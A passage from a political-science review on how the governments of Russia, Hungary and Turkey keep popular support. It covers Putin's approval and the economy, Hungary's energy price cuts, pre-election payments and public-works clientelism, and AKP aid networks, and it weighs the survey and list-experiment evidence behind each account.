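Russian election results are a poor measure of public support. Treisman found no region with turnout above 85 percent in 1999, but ten in 2008. That year, 36 towns and rural districts reported turnout above 99 percent. In 2007, regions with turnout ten percentage points higher gave Putin's party, United Russia, a vote share nine points higher on average. Treisman thinks it more likely that officials pressed people to vote, stuffed ballot boxes or rewrote the results than that voters in these regions were more enthusiastic. Researchers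 therefore measure support for Putin mostly with polls by the Levada Center, an independent Russian organisation.

### The supposed bargain

Many writers have explained Putin's popularity as an exchange. In *Mission to Moscow*, McFaul and Stoner-Weiss set out what they call the conventional explanation, without adopting it. On this account, the state failed and the economy shrank under Yeltsin, whereas under Putin order returned and people lived better than ever, so the loss of democratic gains was a necessary sacrifice. De Vogel describes a similar informal "social contract", in which the public stayed out of politics in return for stability and economic success. Besides higher incomes, Russians were supposed to get a rest from upheaval and a return to great-power status.

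Nobody negotiated such a contract, and the phrase can make ordinary economic voting sound like more than it is. If people merely reward growth, their approval of the president should fall when growth stops. A bargain would also mean that they stay out of politics because they are content with what they get in return, so they should start demanding a say again when the government stops providing it.

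Some evidence suggests that Russians were staying out of politics. In a study of young middle-class people in the 2000s, cited by de Vogel, only 6 percent said they would definitely like to take part in political life. But people may avoid politics because it seems pointless or dangerous, and the same study found frustration with how little the public could see of political decisions. Treisman (2017) also describes accounts of the regime in which public consent matters little, such as those that describe it as a takeover by former security officers or a scheme for looting the country.

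In an October 2010 poll, 34 percent of Russians thought it possible to describe Russia as a democratic state. Putin's approval rating was 79 percent that December. Even if everyone who thought Russia democratic approved of Putin, more than four in ten Russians must have approved of him without being willing to call the country democratic. Ignorance is therefore not a good explanation for their acquiescence. They may not have felt that they were giving up much. De Vogel notes that many Russians associated democracy with the chaos and economic collapse of the 1990s.

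### Approval and the economy

In *Presidential Popularity in a Hybrid Regime*, Treisman (2011) tested whether the economy explains the ratings of Yeltsin and Putin. He compared both presidents' approval from 1991 onward with how Russians judged the economy, and also considered wars, terrorist attacks and control of the media. Approval closely followed these judgements, which reflected real economic conditions. Treisman concludes that economic conditions under each president explain Yeltsin's decline and Putin's popularity well, although the other factors also mattered.

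In a later article, Treisman measured how closely Putin's approval followed public views of the economy between 2000 and 2010. He subtracted the percentage of people who called the economy bad or very bad from the percentage who called it good or very good. The correlation between this balance and Putin's approval was 0.61, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring the figure suggests that views of the economy account for a little over a third of the variation in approval, which is a lot for a single influence but leaves room for others. For example, Putin's rating rose above the level expected from the economy during election campaigns and at the time of the 2008 war with Georgia.

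*Questioning Putin's Popularity* disputes the conclusion, arguing that ratings as high as Putin's last for many years only in authoritarian states, and that his record cannot explain them without the government's control of politics. The only feature of authoritarian rule in Treisman's 2011 analysis is press freedom, which is a crude measure of news bias. Between 85 and 94 percent of Russians got their news most often from television, where they could see Putin scolding ministers and governors for problems they might otherwise have blamed on him.

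Both arguments may be right, since the economy can explain why Putin's rating rose and fell, while the lack of serious rivals and critical news helps to explain why it was so high even at its low points. Treisman found that people's views of the economy followed real conditions, so television could not easily have convinced them of a boom that wasn't happening.

None of this establishes that people accepted the loss of elected governors because their incomes were rising. Treisman's later article has better evidence. In 2010, 85 percent of Russians who wanted the authorities to be stronger approved of Putin, as did 74 percent of those who wanted society to have more control over the authorities. So most people who wanted more checks on the government still supported Putin, who had removed them. They may have thought his economic record made up for the lost checks, or they may have given checks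 little weight when judging him.

### The recession and the fall in Putin's rating

The world financial crisis reached Russia in late 2008, and the economy shrank by nearly 8 percent in 2009. Yet positive ratings of Putin's performance were 81 percent in June 2007 and still 79 percent in June 2009, according to research that de Vogel cites. They should have fallen further if Russians had been supporting the government in return for income. People who had recently lost their jobs were no less likely than others to support the government, though those who were owed wages were slightly less likely to.

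This is evidence against the idea that Russians supported Putin simply because of what they personally gained. It fits better with the idea that voters were trying to judge the government's competence and did not blame it for the crisis. Another study de Vogel discusses found that 40 percent of Russians could not name anyone, at home or abroad, who was responsible for the crisis. Rosenfeld notes in *The Popularity Costs of Economic Crisis* that scholars still had a poor understanding of how voters in such regimes decide whom to blame for a worsening economy.

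Putin's rating fell only after the economy had begun to recover. In March 2011 it reached 69 percent, its lowest since mid-2005, which Levada put down to a sense that the economy was stagnating (The Moscow Times, *Putin's Approval Rating Hits 2005 Low*, 2011). By December it was 63 percent. In *Putin's popularity since 2010*, Treisman (2014) found the decline puzzling because Russians' views of the economy had hardly changed over the year.

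He compared polls from late 2010 and late 2011 to find out who had stopped supporting the country's leaders. Support had fallen in every social group he examined, by 10 points even in small towns and the countryside. It had fallen about equally among people who wanted more control over the authorities and people who wanted a stronger state. The clearest difference was between people with different views of the economy. Among those who thought it was doing badly, approval of the leaders dropped from 51 to 28 percent, almost three times as fast as among those who thought it was doing well.

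Treisman suggests that many Russians had seen the recession as temporary and trusted Putin to bring back the boom, but had given up hope by late 2011. They thought no worse of the economy than before, but they now blamed the government for it. Treisman calls the data "far from definitive". If he is right, Russians had been supporting Putin partly because they still expected growth, which is why support could survive a deep recession and then fall during a recovery.

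### The protests of 2011–12

In September 2011 Putin announced that he would return to the presidency, which he had left in 2008 to become prime minister. Many Russians thought the parliamentary elections that December were fraudulent. The first protests in Moscow drew 5,000 to 7,000 people. De Vogel reports that before the presidential election in March 2012, crowds reached 100,000 to 120,000, the largest since the fall of the Soviet Union. The protesters demanded fair elections and, increasingly, Putin's removal.

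Many prosperous professionals in Moscow joined the 2011 protests, even though Russia's economy was growing again. They were demanding honest elections, not higher pay. This counts against the strict version of the bargain, under which people who had done well out of the boom would not protest as long as the economy was growing.

A looser version of the argument is more plausible, in which the recession may have broken the government's side of the bargain but people took time to react. De Vogel suggests that professionals with savings, or with jobs that depended on foreign investment, felt the effects for longer than factory workers did. Foreign investment in Russia fell from 75 billion dollars in 2008 to 36.5 billion in 2009, and had recovered to only 53 billion by 2011. One survey also found that Russians hurt by the crisis had a lower opinion of how democracy worked in Russia, especially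 if they were middle-class and worked in the private sector. But an explanation that allows a two-year delay is difficult to disprove, and the fraud itself is a simpler explanation for the timing.

The protesters were also unrepresentative of the people who had lost faith in Putin. Treisman defined the "creative class" as people in Moscow and St Petersburg who had higher education and owned a notebook computer. They turned against Putin faster than most, but there were too few of them to explain much of the national fall in his ratings. His ratings were particularly low in provincial cities, where far fewer people protested. Withdrawing approval from a president and demanding checks on his power were largely separate decisions. The economy mattered more for the first, and electoral fraud for the second.

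Putin won the presidential election in March 2012, and the protests dwindled over the rest of the year. His approval stayed in the 60s through 2013, even as annual economic growth slowed from 4.8 percent in early 2012 to 1.2 percent in the third quarter of 2013. Treisman noted that the slowdown had not yet affected most people's incomes and jobs, and expected Putin's rating to fall if it did.

State-employed professionals, a large part of the middle class, had mostly stayed away from the protests. In *Reevaluating the Middle-Class Protest Paradigm*, Rosenfeld (2017) compared protesters surveyed by pollsters at the demonstrations with the population as a whole. The method comes from epidemiology, where researchers often look for the causes of a disease by comparing people who have it with people who do not. If state-employed professionals made up 10 percent of the population but only 5 percent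 of the protesters, for instance, they were protesting at half the average rate.

Professionals who worked for the state were significantly less likely to protest against the fraud than those in private firms. Rosenfeld estimates that another 90,000 people would have joined the protests if state professionals had turned out at the same rate, nearly as many as were in the largest crowd. The difference remained after she took political views into account, which she needed to do because people who already sympathise with the government may be more likely to choose state jobs. She attributes the difference to people's resources and to what they personally stood to gain or lose by protesting.

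*The Autocratic Middle Class* (Rosenfeld 2021) extends the argument to other post-Soviet countries. Scholars have long expected economic growth to produce a middle class that demands democracy. Rosenfeld argues that whether the middle class does so depends on who employs it, because authoritarian governments often employ much of it in ministries, public services and state companies. A Russian teacher and a Russian software developer may both have doubled their incomes in the 2000s, but only the teacher would have been protesting against her own employer.

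## Price cuts, tax refunds and pensions in Hungary, 2010 to 2022

Hungary had no boom like Turkey's or Russia's when Orbán's government began preparing for the 2014 election. The economy shrank by 1.7 percent in 2012, and forecasters expected little or no growth in 2013. *Hungarian government's struggle against foreign energy companies* (2013), an analysis by the Warsaw research institute OSW, describes cuts in household energy prices as the key element of Fidesz's election strategy. Almost every household pays for energy, so the government could use these cuts to lower living costs widely even if it could not make incomes grow.

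### Winning credit without conditions

Lower energy prices were a programmatic benefit, so people would not lose them by voting for the opposition. The price cuts could therefore win votes only by changing what people thought of the government or its rivals. People in public works jobs, by contrast, depended on their mayor and risked losing their jobs if they voted for the opposition.

Szabó and Reiff (2025) suggest in *Mobilizing Rural Support* that voters may conclude from such a benefit that the ruling party can get things done and is on the side of people like them. People who receive nothing may conclude the same. A woman whose children have grown up gets no family tax refund, but she may approve of a government that gives one to her daughter.

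Voters may also fear that the opposition would abolish the benefit for everyone, though a single vote can do little to prevent that.

In either case, people have to notice the benefit and connect it with the government. To make sure that they did, the Hungarian government required every utility bill from February 2013 to display the household's savings in an orange field, the colour of the Fidesz party. According to The Orange Files' *Government Public Utility Fee Cuts*, the consumer protection authority fined seven companies a total of 56.5 million forints, about 185,000 euros, for not following the format.

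### The energy price cuts

The government cut household prices for gas, electricity and district heating by 10 percent in January 2013 and by another 11.1 percent that November. A third law lowered gas prices by 6.5 percent from 1 April 2014, five days before the election, and made smaller cuts to electricity and heating prices that autumn. Together, the three cuts lowered household gas prices by about 25 percent.

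In the first half of 2010, Hungarian households paid the highest gas prices in the European Union relative to their purchasing power, and the second-highest electricity prices. Opposition parties had little to gain by resisting the cuts. According to XpatLoop's *Hungary's Lawmakers Approve Third Utility Bill Cut* (2014), parliament passed the third law by 298 votes to 7. Fidesz and its ally had fewer than 298 votes on their own.

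In 2015 the government put the total savings from its utility price cuts at 334 billion forints for 3.8 million households over two years (Daily News Hungary, *Utility cuts leave HUF 334 bn with households, says govt official*). That is roughly 135 euros per household a year, about half what Fidesz politicians had forecast. Richer households gained most, while many poorer ones used fuels sold at market prices, such as firewood. *The Hungarian utility cost reduction programme* (Szép and Weiner, 2020) found that most households benefited, but that energy use rose and investment in energy suffered.

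The cuts also gave the government a popular reason to remove a check on its power. Energy companies challenged the first cut in January 2013, and a Budapest court ruled in favour of the gas companies. On 14 March parliament replaced the energy regulator with a new one. Companies could contest the new regulator's price decrees only in the constitutional court. By then Fidesz had begun collecting signatures for a petition supporting the cuts, under the slogan "Hungary Will Not Give In!" It later said that 2.3 million people had signed.

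In this dispute, voters who wanted lower bills had a direct reason to side with the government against the courts. Similarly, poor voters in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues give up checks on power to protect a transfer. But people could sign a petition for cheaper gas without knowing about the new limits on the courts. Some may also have signed because they resented foreign profits, since most of the large energy companies were German or French.

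### Benefits and lost checks side by side

The table sets the main benefits beside changes to the courts, media and elections in the same years.

| Period | Benefits | Changes to checks |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | Larger tax allowance for families with children | Weaker constitutional court, new media regulator, new constitution and new electoral law |
| 2013 | Energy prices cut by 20% | Constitutional amendment repealing the constitutional court's rulings from before 2012; no review of energy prices by ordinary courts |
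| 2014 | Third energy price cut | First election under the new electoral law |
| 2015–18 | Housing grants for families | More than 400 media outlets placed under one pro-government foundation |
| 2019–22 | Village programmes, thirteenth-month pension, tax refund, caps on fuel and food prices | Stricter rules for parties that want to run a national list |

Except in the dispute over energy prices, no benefit is obviously linked to the loss of a particular check on power. The largest benefits came shortly before elections, while most changes to checks came in the years between. This timing would help the government if voters remember recent gains better than older losses.

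The changes to the electoral system also reduced the votes Fidesz needed. Its share of the list vote fell from 53 percent in 2010 to 45 percent in 2014, so the energy price cuts can at best have limited its losses. Yet it kept its two-thirds majority, winning 96 of 106 single-member districts with 44 percent of the district vote, because several opposition parties split the rest. Szwed (2025) argues in *Choice Illusions* that such changes in Hungary and Poland together removed crucial safeguards for democratic elections, even where a single change had no dramatic effect. *How Viktor Orbán Wins* (2022) concludes that new social benefits were important to Orbán's victory in the 2022 election, but that the rules he had established since 2010 mattered more.

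### The payments before the 2022 election

In October 2021 the government announced a stimulus worth about 15 percent of Hungary's annual output (GDP). Roughly a third of it was to go directly to individuals, according to *Programmatic Subsidies and Democratic Backsliding in the EU* (Reiff, Szabó and Pepinsky 2023). *The Political Economy of Transfers, Public Opinion and Policy Preferences* (Szabó 2023), a fuller account of the same research, estimates that the measures raised household income by about 3 percent of GDP. By comparison, cash transfer programmes in 16 Latin American countries cost 0.33 percent of GDP on average.

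Working parents got back the income tax they had paid in 2021, up to 809,000 forints, or nearly two and a half months of average take-home pay. Pensioners received a thirteenth monthly payment in February 2022, two months before the election. A left-wing government had abolished this payment in 2009. The Orbán government had planned to restore it a week's worth at a time by 2024, but instead paid it in full in 2022. The tax refund and the extra pension payment both gave more to people with higher incomes. The government also capped the price of petrol from November 2021 and of several basic foods from February 2022.

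About 1.9 million people received a letter that credited the government with their tax refund and warned them against the opposition by accusing the previous left-wing government of having cut family allowances. The refund was a single payment, so it could not make anyone dependent on the government for long. Some of the other help did not last either. In August 2022, four months after the election, the government limited its lowest energy prices to average levels of consumption.

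### Did recipients vote differently?

Reiff and colleagues used a survey of 1,023 people taken shortly after the election. Of these, 44 percent had received at least one subsidy. Eligible people got the refund and the pension automatically, so Fidesz supporters could not have received them more often by applying more often. The researchers compared recipients with non-recipients in the same town, adjusting for age, education, work and religion.

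Recipients were about 3 to 5 percentage points more likely to have voted for Fidesz, a difference that could be due to chance. By comparison, very religious people were 48 points more likely to vote for Fidesz than people who were not religious.

This is weak evidence that the money had no effect. With so few respondents, the 3-point estimate is compatible with anything from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 14. The effect of the pension is particularly hard to study because 94 percent of retired respondents received it and hardly any working people did, which leaves few similar people with and without it to compare. The method would also miss any effect on people who received nothing but liked what the government was doing for others.

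Szabó argues that the payments worked mainly by keeping potential opposition voters at home. Support for other parties was 21 points lower among tax refund recipients with only primary education than among similar people without the refund, and 25 points lower among pension recipients in Budapest. But Szabó examined 27 combinations of subsidy and social group, and one or two would probably look significant by chance. For all recipients together, the difference was 7 points and not statistically significant.

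### The list experiment

Some people may not want to tell an interviewer that money influenced their vote. A list experiment lets them reveal it indirectly. Researchers divide respondents at random into two groups and show one group four harmless statements and the other the same four plus a sensitive one. Respondents say how many statements apply to them, but not which ones, so the interviewer usually cannot tell whether a particular person counted the sensitive one. If the first group counts 2.4 statements on average and the second 2.6, the sensitive statement seems to apply to about 20 percent of people.

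Reiff and colleagues gave 485 Fidesz voters two lists of possible reasons for their choice, such as the party's defence of Christian values or the incompetence of the opposition. Each person saw one sensitive reason, having received the tax refund or the thirteenth-month pension, on only one of the two lists, so each half of the sample served as a comparison for the other. An estimated 20 percent of Fidesz voters counted these payments among their reasons, combining 16 percent from one list and 24 percent from the other. That would be about 9 percent of all voters.

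If these people were reporting the effect of their own payments, the estimate should be close to zero among those who had received none. It was 21 percent among non-recipients and 18.5 percent among recipients.

Some non-recipients may have thought of a husband's refund or a mother's pension. Others may have approved of the government's generosity in general, which would fit the idea that broad benefits also impress people who do not get them. But people may also give a higher number just because the list is longer. Giving a third group an irrelevant fifth statement would have tested this.

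When the researchers openly asked Fidesz voters for the most important reason for their vote, 11 percent of recipients chose subsidies, compared with 1 percent of non-recipients. One would expect this gap if people were answering about their own payments, and it makes the list experiment's result for non-recipients harder to believe.

Some recipients also said that the money had affected their vote. Of those who voted for Fidesz, 10 percent said that the subsidy had got them to vote, and another 7 percent said that they would otherwise have chosen a different party. Szabó calculates that these answers imply the subsidy added about 5 points to Fidesz's lead, though people are poor judges of what they would have done without it.

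Fidesz won by about 20 points, so the subsidies seem unlikely to have swung the election, though Reiff and colleagues think they could have. A much smaller effect could still have mattered for checks on its power, because Fidesz won 135 seats, only two more than it needed for another two-thirds majority.

### Is it proper to vote for subsidies?

In the same survey, 67 percent of respondents thought the subsidies had encouraged others to vote for Fidesz. Of this group, 63 percent said it was not appropriate to vote for the party for that reason. But 60 percent of the Fidesz voters in the group considered it appropriate, compared with 17 percent of the opposition voters.

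Most of those who believed that subsidies won votes attributed this to economic hardship rather than to Fidesz's care for people or its support for families. Opposition voters were especially likely to cite hardship. Many Hungarians therefore seem to have seen voting for a party because of subsidies as understandable but wrong. Fidesz voters may have approved of it because they thought the payments were good policy. The question did not mention courts or the media, so we cannot tell from the answers whether people would have accepted the payments as compensation for weaker checks.

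### Villages just before a local election

In July 2019, three months before local elections, the government introduced two programmes for small settlements. The Hungarian Village Programme paid for roads, clinics and community buildings in places with fewer than 5,000 inhabitants. The second offered housing grants to families in those places where the population was also shrinking. Commercial banks decided on the grants according to published rules, while a minister chose which villages got money for public projects.

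The minister's choices favoured places where Fidesz had done better than expected in 2018. In Turkey, by contrast, Luca found that contested provinces gained most. The housing grants had no such link with earlier support for Fidesz.

Szabó and Reiff studied 3,000 settlements with fewer than 10,000 inhabitants, using five elections before the programmes began and one afterwards. They compared the change in Fidesz's vote share in eligible places with the change in ineligible ones. If its share rose by 5 points in eligible villages and by 3 points elsewhere, the estimated effect of the programme would be 2 points. This method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the programme, and they had moved in parallel before 2019.

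Eligibility for the housing grant raised Fidesz's vote by about 1.7 points and turnout by 2.6 points but did not clearly change the opposition's vote, which suggests that the grant brought supporters to the polls rather than winning over opponents. The village programme had no significant effect on Fidesz's vote but lowered turnout and the opposition's vote by about 1.2 points each. Szabó and Reiff interpret this as opposition voters staying at home. They find no evidence that people switched parties, although village-level results cannot rule out some switching in both directions.

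Few people could have received a housing grant by the time they voted. Banks had approved only 1,500 applications across the 2,479 eligible villages, which had about two million voters in total. If the estimate is right, most of the extra votes must have come from people who hoped for a grant or liked the government's attention to villages.

The size of the gain is less certain. An earlier version of the study, in Szabó's 2023 thesis, estimated the combined effect of eligibility for both programmes at 4.3 points, about twice the later estimate. The estimate for the housing grant also depends on comparing shrinking villages with the roughly 400 small ones that were not shrinking. Many of those are probably near cities, where voters may have had other reasons to turn away from Fidesz in 2019.

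### What voters valued

*Orbán 15* (Bíró-Nagy, Csontos and colleagues, 2025), a study by the think tank Policy Solutions, asked 1,000 Hungarians in March 2025 to choose the government's three greatest achievements since 2010. The thirteenth-month pension came first with 33 percent, followed by support for families with 31 percent and control of utility prices with 21 percent. Only 10 percent chose rising wages and living standards.

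Wages had risen faster than prices in every year except 2012 and 2023, but 61 percent of people thought wages had lost value since 2010. The price rises of 2023 probably made people overlook the earlier gains. People may also credit a government more readily for a named government payment than for a pay rise from their employer.

People could value a benefit without supporting the government. Among supporters of Tisza, the opposition party that later won the 2026 election, 29 percent named the pension as one of the greatest achievements, and 51 percent wanted the next government to continue family support. An opposition party could therefore promise to keep the most popular benefits without going against its own supporters.

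Many Fidesz voters may not have known that they were giving up checks on the government. In the survey, only 13 percent of them thought that democracy in Hungary had deteriorated since 2010, while 40 percent thought it had improved. Party loyalty may have influenced these answers, but people who believe that democracy has improved are unlikely to think they have traded part of it for a pension.

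## Benefits that officials can withdraw

Hungarian mayors could decide whether an unemployed person got a place on the public works programme, sweeping streets or planting trees. In 2014 a place paid about 49,000 forints (150 euros) a month, while an unemployed person on welfare got 22,800 forints. By contrast, a mayor could not punish a pensioner for voting for the opposition by stopping her thirteenth monthly payment.

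An official who can hand out a benefit as he likes can also withhold it. If he offers a woman a job in return for her vote, she can refuse and be no worse off. Once she has the job and her family relies on the wage, he can threaten to take the job away. People tend to mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining it, so the threat probably influences her more than the original offer did. The threat works only if she cannot easily replace the job and thinks he may find out how she voted, or at least whether she voted.

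### The mayor's power over public work

In 2009, before Orbán took office, a left-liberal government in Hungary expanded public works from about 16,000 workers to more than 90,000 and let mayors select them. *The Consolidation of Authoritarian Rule in Rural Hungary* (Szombati, 2021), which draws on fieldwork in the village of Gyöngyöspata, reports that the local labour office has the final say but in practice approves whoever the mayor recommends.

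Orbán's government replaced the scheme in 2011 with a larger one that employed 223,000 people at its peak in 2016. It paid 70 percent of the national minimum wage, and the labour code did not protect its workers. The government also cut unemployment assistance from nine months to three. People who did not spend at least 30 days a year in public work or another registered job lost their right to welfare, so in a village without other employers, someone the mayor never picked could end up with neither the wage nor the benefit. Even in 2016, there were more poor households than places in the scheme.

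Mayors used their power in very different ways. In Gyöngyöspata, a mayor from the far-right party Jobbik took office in 2011 and gave supervisors video cameras to monitor the 40 public workers, 35 of whom were Roma. The village notary used the footage to expel three of them for disorderly conduct, and they lost their welfare benefits for three years. The Fidesz mayor who replaced him in 2014 stopped the harassment. In other villages, mayors let good workers take seasonal jobs or time off to look after sick relatives.

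Szombati argues that mayors across the country moved from punishing the poor to rewarding those who cooperated, partly because budget cuts had made villages depend on public workers' labour. But few researchers have followed the same villages over time, so the reports of better treatment may come from villages whose mayors were less harsh to begin with.

The mayors themselves depended on the government for money. In a leaked conversation from 2011, the head of the regional development council told Gyöngyöspata's Jobbik mayor that funding in the district would go only to people he personally vouched for. Szombati reports that this helped dissuade wavering villagers from re-electing the mayor in 2014. So even villagers who had never needed public work could expect to lose something by voting for an opposition candidate.

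### What a secret ballot hides

A secret ballot hides which party people choose, but anyone outside the polling station can see who turns up. If a mayor gives jobs mainly to known supporters, he only has to check that they vote. In one village in Heves county, local organisers checked turnout against a list of all known Fidesz supporters. Officials can also judge people by what they do in public between elections, as Venezuela's government did with those who signed a petition against Chávez.

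Voters can also be made to reveal how they vote. *A szegények voksa* (2015), a study of public works and elections by the Hungarian organisations Átlátszó, K-Monitor, Political Capital and Transparency International Magyarország, describes villagers who proved their loyalty by taking a helper into the booth or showing their completed ballot to the mayor's representative. Where this is the custom, a person who insists on voting in secret looks like an opponent.

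In the smallest places, officials can learn something about how individuals voted from the result alone. In Felsőregmec, where 38 percent of working-age people had joined the winter public works programme, Fidesz won 80 votes in April 2014, or 88 percent of the total. About eleven people voted for anyone else, and a mayor could probably guess who most of them were.

Even a small risk of discovery can discourage someone from voting for the opposition. Suppose a public worker thinks there is a one in twenty chance that the mayor will find out she did so and deny her six months' work, about as much as people usually got in a year. She would then receive welfare instead of her wage, which is 26,200 forints a month less, and lose about 157,000 forints in all. On average the risk costs her nearly 8,000 forints, a third of a month's welfare, while her vote has almost no chance of changing who governs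 Hungary.

### How many villagers felt threatened

The political scientists Isabela Mares and Lauren Young measured how common such pressure was at the April 2014 election. Their study was the first to document clientelism in Hungarian elections, according to ScienceBlog's *Study documents electoral corruption in Hungary*. In the weeks after the vote, interviewers questioned 1,860 people in 93 rural communities with fewer than 10,000 inhabitants. Mares and Young chose three fairly poor counties where they expected to find clientelism, so their figures are probably higher than the national ones.

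They used list experiments, as did the later study of Hungary's tax refund. Each of their four lists had three ordinary election events, such as people voting at different times of day, plus a sensitive statement that only half of the respondents heard.

Two of the statements were about rewards. About 7 percent of respondents had been offered a gift, food or drink for their vote, and 5 percent expected a favour from the mayor's men if they voted well. The other two were about threats, with estimates between 5 and 7 percent. Some respondents had worried that a relative would lose public work if they voted "wrong", and others that they would owe more to a creditor. In some villages, residents said that mayors protected illegal moneylenders in return for help getting out the vote.

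These percentages are small partly because most villagers had no public benefit to lose. About 30 percent of respondents lived in families that received welfare. If everyone who worried about losing public work belonged to one of these families, the worry affected roughly a fifth of such families. People who received welfare, public work or credit were 13 percentage points more likely than others to worry about this.

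The question measured fear, which people can feel even if no one has threatened them. A villager may have heard what happened to a neighbour, or may assume that the mayor keeps track. But fear can change how people vote even when it is unjustified.

Most people who reported threats were not opponents of the government. Respondents were more likely to report threats if they felt close to a party, or if they supported their mayor's party, which was nearly always Fidesz. Mares and Young argue that mayors give work to supporters first and then threaten to take it away to make sure they vote. If so, the threats mainly raised turnout among people who already preferred Fidesz.

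That conclusion depends on people having felt loyal to the party before they got the job. The interviewers asked about both after the election, so someone may have begun to feel close to Fidesz because its mayor had hired her. To check this, Mares and Young predicted party closeness from people's views on welfare and minorities, which a job is less likely to change. The result for moneylenders held up well, but the one for public work became less certain.

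Threats can also win votes from people who receive nothing. Mares and Young found that coercion was more likely where many residents did not qualify for public work, especially if a large group of very poor people did. A mayor who treats recipients harshly may please neighbours who think them lazy. In Gyöngyöspata, most of the 50 or so non-Roma villagers whom Szombati asked in 2014 were satisfied with the Jobbik mayor's harsh measures, because theft had declined and the Roma had "fallen in line".

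### Gratitude or fear

Public works could have won votes for Fidesz without any threats, because people were glad to have the work. One Roma woman told Szombati that without her wage from the program she could not have cooked a warm meal every day for her husband and six children.

*A szegények voksa* compared results in the 2,018 places that had only one polling station. Fidesz won at least 56.6 percent of the vote, an exceptionally good result, in two thirds of the 43 places where at least a quarter of working-age people had public work. It reached that level in half of the places where 15 to 25 percent had public work, 34 percent of those where 5 to 15 percent did, and 38 percent of those where fewer did. Public work therefore seems to have mattered only where it employed a lot of people. Political Capital's *Votes of the poor*, an English summary, warns that this correlation is not evidence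 of fraud.

The timing of the jobs also suited the government. In earlier years the programme had stopped by December and restarted in early spring, but in the winter of 2013–14 it continued until after the election. The number of public workers then fell from 212,000 in April to 99,000 in May. However, there was a good reason to end the winter break, which had forced families to live on welfare alone during the coldest months.

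Róna, Galgóczi and colleagues (2020), in *A Fidesz-titok*, compared places of similar size and education to separate gratitude from fear as reasons for supporting Fidesz. The party was more popular where more people had public work, but this work brought it more votes if the mayor also belonged to Fidesz. If people were simply grateful to Orbán's government for their jobs, their mayor's party should not have mattered. This is good evidence that gratitude alone does not explain the votes, though Fidesz mayors may have run the programme better or made more effort to give the government credit.

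The economist Balázs Reizer and his co-authors reached a similar conclusion in a working paper, according to Corvinus University's *Patronized agents*. They found that the distribution of public work suited Fidesz's political interests and that the programme won votes for the party nationally and for mayors locally. They then compared places on either side of a geographical boundary, assuming that neighbouring places are much alike, and concluded that the extra votes came from the threat of losing public work rather than from the programme's popularity.

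Fear is probably not the only reason poor voters supported Fidesz. Róna and colleagues analysed surveys of 10,800 people and found that 70 percent of the poorest group were not dissatisfied with how their finances had changed. Many of them could have voted for Fidesz for ordinary economic reasons. The other 30 percent are harder to explain, because the opposition was no more popular than the government even among them. In better-off groups, hardly anyone whose finances had worsened supported Fidesz.

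Róna and colleagues suspect local pressure, partly because they found this pattern only outside the capital. But they point out that pro-government media reached far more people than opposition media, especially among the poor. Some poor people may also find it less painful to see the existing order as inevitable than to blame the government for their hardship.

### Party, business and the urban poor in Turkey

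Esen and Gumuscu describe a larger system in Turkey, which they call "triangular dependency". Business owners depend on the AKP for contracts and permits, and the party depends on them for donations and friendly media coverage. Poor city dwellers depend on the party for aid and on businesses for charity, and their votes keep the party in office.

Istanbul's city government gave poor families food stamps that they could spend only in selected shops, often owned by AKP supporters or by companies that the local authorities ran. Much of the money for such aid came from entrepreneurs whom officials had asked to donate to charity funds in return for public contracts. These donations let the party help more people without spending much more public money.

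The AKP also had more than 1.5 million activists in its local branches. They held weekly neighbourhood meetings, identified families in need and passed their names up the party hierarchy. Committees of appointed governors and other officials had some freedom to decide who received state aid. An activist who knew which family needed coal for the winter probably also knew how it voted. Esen and Gumuscu write that the party excluded opponents from benefits, but they do not measure how often this happened.

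### The growth and timing of Turkish aid

Aid expanded under the AKP. In Ankara, the number of families who received food, coal and other goods from the city rose from 37,000 in 2001 to 400,000 in 2008. Istanbul gave cash allowances to about 14,000 people in 2004 and 169,000 in 2016. It distributed 475,000 food stamps in 2006 and almost two million in 2013.

Esen and Gumuscu attribute some of the increases to elections. Besides the rise in aid before the 2009 local elections, they cite a one-time allowance of 63 million lira that the government handed out in 44 provinces on the eve of the 2015 general elections. Social spending in February 2015 was four times as high as a year earlier. Electoral timing alone cannot explain the difference, because February 2014 also came just before local elections, held that March. Istanbul's cash allowances grew every year after 2009, whether or not there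 was an election, which looks more like a steady expansion of the welfare system.

The evidence on where aid went is mixed. Conditional cash transfers go to families that meet requirements such as sending their children to school. The political scientist Erdem Aytaç found in 2014 that the government directed more of these transfers to districts where the AKP faced a strong rival with a similar ideology. This suggests that it was competing for voters who might switch, much as it did when it spent more in contested provinces. Ankara's city government, however, gave out aid mainly in areas where the AKP was already strong.

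The city may have been rewarding loyal voters while the national government pursued undecided ones. Neither pattern shows that a family would have lost its aid if it had voted for another party.

### Fear of the next government

Dahl's costs of toleration and suppression, which Esen and Gumuscu adopt, concern a different fear from the one in Hungarian villages. A public worker who is afraid of her mayor would be safe if he could never learn how she voted. But a secret ballot does not help an AKP supporter who expects the opposition to redirect her aid to other people, because she fears the election result itself.

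One vote can do little to prevent that result, so this fear better explains why she might want the government to weaken the opposition, or at least not object when it does, than why she votes for the AKP.

Esen and Gumuscu cannot directly measure what the government stood to lose by tolerating or suppressing the opposition, so they infer it from opinion polls. They take supporters' hostility to the opposition as a sign that toleration had become risky for the government, and supporters' approval of repression as a sign that suppression had become less so. Almost three quarters of AKP supporters thought that the opposition slowed the government's achievements. After the police violently suppressed the Gezi Park protests of 2013, in which eleven protesters died, 92 percent of AKP supporters regarded the protests as a conspiracy against the government.

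These polls are weak evidence of dependence, because strong partisans and people who watched only pro-government television would probably have given the same answers. A better test would compare AKP voters who received aid with similar AKP voters who did not. If dependence leads voters to support repression, the recipients should be more hostile to the opposition and more willing to accept it being repressed.

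In 2011 and 2012, one of the two researchers and Aytaç interviewed 119 people in six neighbourhoods of the Istanbul districts of Ümraniye and Kartal. Many of the lower-income AKP supporters said they backed the party because its policies had brought them substantial material benefits. Gratitude for these benefits explains that answer as well as fear of losing them does. Most of the interviews also took place before the worst repression, so they cannot establish that these supporters later accepted the repression to protect their benefits.

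### Real needs and older ties

Much of this aid went to people who needed it. In Turkey, recipients included widows, orphans, elderly and disabled people, and unemployed people without social insurance. In Hungary, a large part of the public works money went to less developed districts. One study that Esen and Gumuscu cite found that Turkish aid went disproportionately to Kurds, especially in cities with many migrants from the east. The government may have been trying to win them over, but many of these migrants were also very poor.

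Recipients often remained free to vote as they liked. In Mares and Young's survey, 96 percent of respondents who had voted believed their ballot was secret, and most families on welfare said they did not worry about losing public work. Istanbul elected an opposition mayor in 2019 after an AKP city government had increased aid for years.

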